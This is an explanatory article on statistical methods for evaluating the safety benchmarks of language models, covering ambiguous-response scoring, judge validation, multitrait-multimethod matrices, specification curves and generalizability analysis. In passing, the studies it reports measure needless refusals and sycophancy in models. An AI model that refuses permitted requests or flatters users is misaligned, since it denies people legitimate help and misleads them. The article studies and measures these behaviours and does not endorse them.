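The score given to responses that are neither harmful nor a clear refusal can determine how models rank. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. On most of the safety tests, a judge scored harmful responses 0, safe responses 1 and ambiguous responses, such as gibberish, 0.5. Shaik and colleagues then recalculated the rankings with ambiguous responses scored as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or left out.

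Sixteen of the models had results from two judges on HarmBench and on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe requests. The last column shows how far a model's rank moved on average across the treatments.

| Benchmark | Judge | Ambiguous responses | Mean range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | GPT-4o | 55% | 7.44 |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 405B | 47% | 4.50 |
| Simple Safety Tests | GPT-4o | 6% | 0.75 |
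| Simple Safety Tests | Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 1.19 |

On HarmBench with GPT-4o as the judge, the typical model could move by about seven places out of 16 with no change in its responses. The movement depends partly on the share of ambiguous responses, but closely matched models also change places more easily. On Simple Safety Tests, the Llama judge called fewer responses ambiguous, but the ranks moved slightly more.

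The dominance check shortens this analysis. If an ambiguous response is worth v points, a model's score is

(share safe) + v × (share ambiguous).

If each safe response scores 1, each harmful response 0 and each ambiguous response v, a model's average score is a linear function of v, so a model that leads at both v = 0 and v = 1 leads at every value in between. It also leads if the evaluator excludes ambiguous responses, because it has more safe responses and fewer harmful ones. Suppose model A's responses are 10% safe, 80% ambiguous and 10% harmful, while model B's are 60% safe, 10% ambiguous and 30% harmful. They tie when 10 + 80v = 60 + 10v, which gives v ≈ 0.71. B leads if ambiguous responses get the usual score of 0.5, and A leads if they count as safe.

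The right value for an ambiguous response, such as gibberish, depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Gibberish does no harm, so counting it as safe makes sense if the only concern is what a model outputs. But it doesn't show whether the model would refuse if it understood the request. Ambiguous responses were more common among models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, so part of the score may reflect ability rather than safety.

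Shaik and colleagues recommend publishing the share of ambiguous responses. They also propose multiplying the mean score by the share that was not ambiguous. This adjusted score would be 0 both for a model that produced only gibberish and for one that complied with every harmful request, so reporting the shares of safe, harmful and ambiguous responses is more useful than reporting the adjusted score.

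### Validation against labels and outcomes

To validate a metric, evaluators need a sample of responses from every system, labeled by people who have not seen the metric's results. They can then calculate how often the metric matches the human labels, its error rates for each system, and whether systems that score better on the metric also do better according to the labels.

Raw agreement can look impressive when harmful responses are rare. If 90% of responses are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

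kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The judge that calls everything safe gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of its automated judge, GPT-5.2, with those of two people on 300 responses in ten languages. Kappa was 0.80 to 0.83, and the judge and the human labelers agreed on whether a response was safe 93–97% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge is accurate in general. However, the sample came only from GPT, DeepSeek and Grok models, while the study also compared Claude and Gemini models. The judge's error rates could be higher for those two families, and correcting for judge error requires separate rates for each system.

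Checking a metric's direction takes fewer labels than measuring its accuracy precisely. If a metric is only guessing, its AUROC on p positive and q negative cases has a standard error of about

√[ (p + q + 1) / (12pq) ].

With 50 of each, this is 0.058. An AUROC of 0.35 would then be clear evidence of inversion, while 0.45 could easily be noise.

A metric that tends to score harmful responses above harmless ones may still rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose longer answers are more often harmful within each model, but the safest model writes the longest refusals. Length then has an AUROC above 0.5 for every model but still ranks the safest one as the most dangerous. Evaluators comparing systems should therefore check whether the metric ranks them in the same order as their human-labelled rates of harm.

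A stronger test compares the metric with behaviour or real outcomes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings of their responses to other prompts. Its main standard is human ratings of 300 responses, because language model judges might share biases with the models they rate. The questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly. Without evidence from behaviour or outcomes, human labels can only show whether a metric matches the labellers' definition of harm.

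### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two tests may agree because they measure the same property or because they use the same format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating these explanations by measuring several properties with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

In a hypothetical example, evaluators test many models for social bias and sycophancy, each in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and calculate how strongly the models' scores on these tests correlate.

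| | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Bias, open-ended | Sycophancy, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Bias, open-ended | | | 0.70 |

Convergent validity is low, since the two bias tests correlate at 0.30 and the two sycophancy tests at 0.35. Discriminant validity requires tests of different properties to correlate less than tests of the same property. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which uses the matrix to assess ergonomic measures, lists Campbell and Fiske's criteria, one of which is that this should hold even when the tests of different properties use the same method. The example fails this criterion badly, because the tests that share a format correlate at 0.75 and 0.70. The tests seem to measure how models handle a format more than they measure bias or sycophancy.

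*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Existing benchmarks don't fill a complete matrix, because nobody designed them to cover every property in every format. The researchers instead gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as bias or refusal, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

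Benchmarks with the same safety label often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label, so separate scores for reasoning and knowledge may not measure separate abilities. Sometimes, benchmarks that shared a format or scoring method correlated more strongly than those that shared a label.

To test whether a benchmark has the wrong label, they calculated

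(mean correlation with the other label's benchmarks) − (mean correlation with its own label's benchmarks),

using the size of each correlation and ignoring its sign. Accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in companies' reports on new models. A model could improve on it by reasoning better, without becoming less biased in other ways.

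Ignoring the sign of a correlation is reasonable when the question is whether two benchmarks are related, but it would hide an inverted metric. A bias test that correlated at −0.8 with every other bias test would look like an excellent match. Evaluators worried about reversals should therefore keep the signs.

A weak correlation between two benchmarks, like a reversal, does not show whether one of them is invalid or they measure different things. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends using theory to predict which properties should be related before looking at the correlations. Without such predictions, researchers can explain almost any pattern afterwards. Even two metrics that correlate at 0.95 across 50 very different models can disagree about the two best ones.

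### Specification curves

Even with a single dataset, evaluators must decide which models to include, how to treat unreadable answers and which statistical model to fit. A specification is one complete set of such decisions. To draw a specification curve, researchers list the defensible options, run every combination, and plot the results from lowest to highest, showing the decisions behind each one. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) classes the method as a form of multiverse analysis, a broader family of methods that make researchers' choices visible.

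Gringras listed 29 choices for his study of scaffolds. His main specification curve varied three of them, giving 18 specifications, and an exploratory curve varied nine, giving 384. In the first version of the paper, splitting a task into sub-questions lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 main specifications, by 27% to 48%. In the exploratory curve, the median fall was 28%, and the effect was statistically significant in 92.6% of specifications. The effect of adding a critic was much less stable and was significant in 43.5% of specifications.

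The 384 specifications are a small fraction of the roughly 5.4 billion that combining every option on the list of 29 would have produced. They also all used the same set of responses, so the curve could not reveal a problem that affected every specification, such as the missing answer options.

The choice of scorer had larger effects. Gringras compared a keyword rule with a language model judge on 168 responses to borderline requests. Splitting tasks seemed to raise needless refusals by 32.1 percentage points under the keyword rule and 1.2 points under the judge. One result for DeepSeek changed from −14.2 to +3.6 points. In the revised paper, from October 2026, Gringras concludes that the keyword rule would have changed four of his five exploratory findings. He also reports a 4.8-point gap between formats on social bias, down from 16.2, while the 7.3-point loss from splitting tasks is unchanged.

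The share of specifications that favour a conclusion depends on which specifications the evaluator includes, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. Suppose one metric favours model A and another favours model B, and an evaluator combines each with three rules for handling missing answers, giving six specifications. Three of them favour A. If the evaluator adds four near-copies of the first metric, 15 of 18 specifications favour A, although there is no new evidence.

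Researchers disagree about how to read these curves. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualising them, distinguishes focusing on the estimates from focusing on the specifications. It cites an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications whose results suggested that political science lacks robustness, and notes that scholars tend to prefer focusing on the specifications. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) shows why that can be more useful. Few of its specifications reproduced the original study's outcome, and the curve showed that much of the disagreement came from how researchers had modelled time. A safety evaluator could similarly learn that the sign of the estimate depends on the judge but not on the rule for missing answers, and then focus on checking the judge.

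### Generalizability analysis

Generalizability analysis asks how far a ranking of systems would hold up with other benchmarks or judges. It separates the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from stable differences between models, while another, the interaction, comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others. *AI Cartography* (2026) defines the generalizability coefficient as the ratio of true variance to expected observed variance. In a simple case with n benchmarks,

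G = V / (V + I/n),

where V is the variance of the stable differences and I is the variance of the interaction, including any noise. A G of 1 means that the average score ranks models perfectly reliably, and a G of 0 means that it contains no stable differences at all. If V is 20 and I is 60, G is 0.25 with one benchmark, 0.57 with four and 0.80 with 12.

In the first version of his paper, Gringras estimated G for six models on four safety benchmarks and got 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.752. He concluded that a composite safety score would have zero reliability because there was no single property of safety for it to measure. The interval does not support such a strong claim, since it also includes values at which a composite would be fairly reliable.

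Researchers estimate V by subtracting I/n, the part that the interaction would produce by itself, from the variance of the models' average scores. If the result is negative, they report zero, so estimates of exactly zero are common in small studies. Gringras's estimate was slightly negative before being set to zero.

In the example with a V of 20 and four benchmarks, the averages have a true variance of 20 + 15 = 35. The estimate of V is zero whenever the observed variance is 15 or less. With only six models and normally distributed scores, this happens about one time in six, even if the evaluator knows I exactly. A study could therefore report a G of zero when the true value is 0.57.

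Gringras also calculated that G would stay at zero with up to 12 benchmarks. This adds no evidence, because the formula gives zero for any number of benchmarks if V is zero. In the revised version, the estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and he no longer says that reliability is zero. He argues instead that such an uncertain composite should not be used to decide whether to release a model, and the data support this.

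Some safety properties do seem to be correlated. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one type of harmful request generally refuse others. In one dataset, the main factor behind the models' responses was 7.4 times as strong as the next one, though in a second dataset it was only 3.3 times as strong. This is consistent with Gringras's result, because Zhang and colleagues tested only harmful requests, while Gringras combined tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. A composite may therefore be reliable for a narrow property but not for a broad one.

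The same analysis can show whether to pay for more test items or more judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that extra items do nothing to reduce the variance that arises when judges favour different systems. Only extra judges reduce it. The smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect is about

1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

If each judge's bias for or against a system has a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one judge cannot reliably detect differences below about 8.3 points, however many items it has. Four judges with independent biases would lower that limit to about 4.2 points.

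Averaging scores from several judges can produce reliable measurements. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used seven language models to measure 13 properties of text, such as sentiment, and found an average reliability coefficient of 0.84 for their combined scores. But reliable scores can still be invalid, because averaging does not remove errors that the judges share.

### A procedure for evaluators

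These methods are most useful in a fixed order, because some decisions lose their value once the evaluator has seen the results.

1. State the decision and define the construct, including the users or attackers, the number of attempts, the setting and the harms that count.
2. Choose a primary metric, a rule for reaching a conclusion and a short list of defensible alternatives. Publish them with a date before collecting data.
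3. Collect responses in every format and by every route that matters for the decision. Save each response and score, not just the averages.
4. Have people label a random sample from each system without knowing which system wrote it. Check the metric's direction and error rates, and correct or replace it if necessary before comparing the systems.
5. Calculate the difference on the primary metric with a confidence interval, then recalculate it with the alternatives. Check for dominance and find the break-even weights.
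6. If there are many systems, report the inversion rate and the pairs responsible. If there are several benchmarks, examine their correlations and the generalizability coefficient before combining them.
7. Publish the component measurements for each system, including the share of responses at each severity level, refusals, ambiguous answers, results for each number of attempts and the judge's error rates.
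8. State any condition on which the conclusion depends, such as "B is safer unless a severe harm counts more than 2.5 times as much as a moderate one."

Choosing a primary metric in advance does not guarantee a good choice. Gringras registered a set of sycophancy questions, then realised that they tested factual knowledge and had to replace them, but registration made the change visible. Registration also helped with scoring, as an early draft of his paper used the keyword rule instead of the registered judge, and he later returned to the judge.

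Some steps take much more work than others. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 400 requests with ten attempts each, which produces 8,000 responses. Changing the severity weights or the treatment of ambiguous answers takes almost no extra work. Adding another judge requires 8,000 more gradings, and adding another format requires 8,000 new responses as well. If two people each label 200 responses per model at three minutes a response, the labelling takes 40 hours in total for two models and would take 260 hours for 13.

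Publishing components also has drawbacks. Some harmful responses are too dangerous to release, so evaluators may have to publish labels and counts without the text, which makes their work harder to check. A longer list of results also makes cherry-picking easier, so evaluators should identify the primary metric wherever they present the others. Evaluators who follow the procedure will also have to report more often that the data do not show which model is safer, and a client who needs to choose one may not want to pay for that answer.
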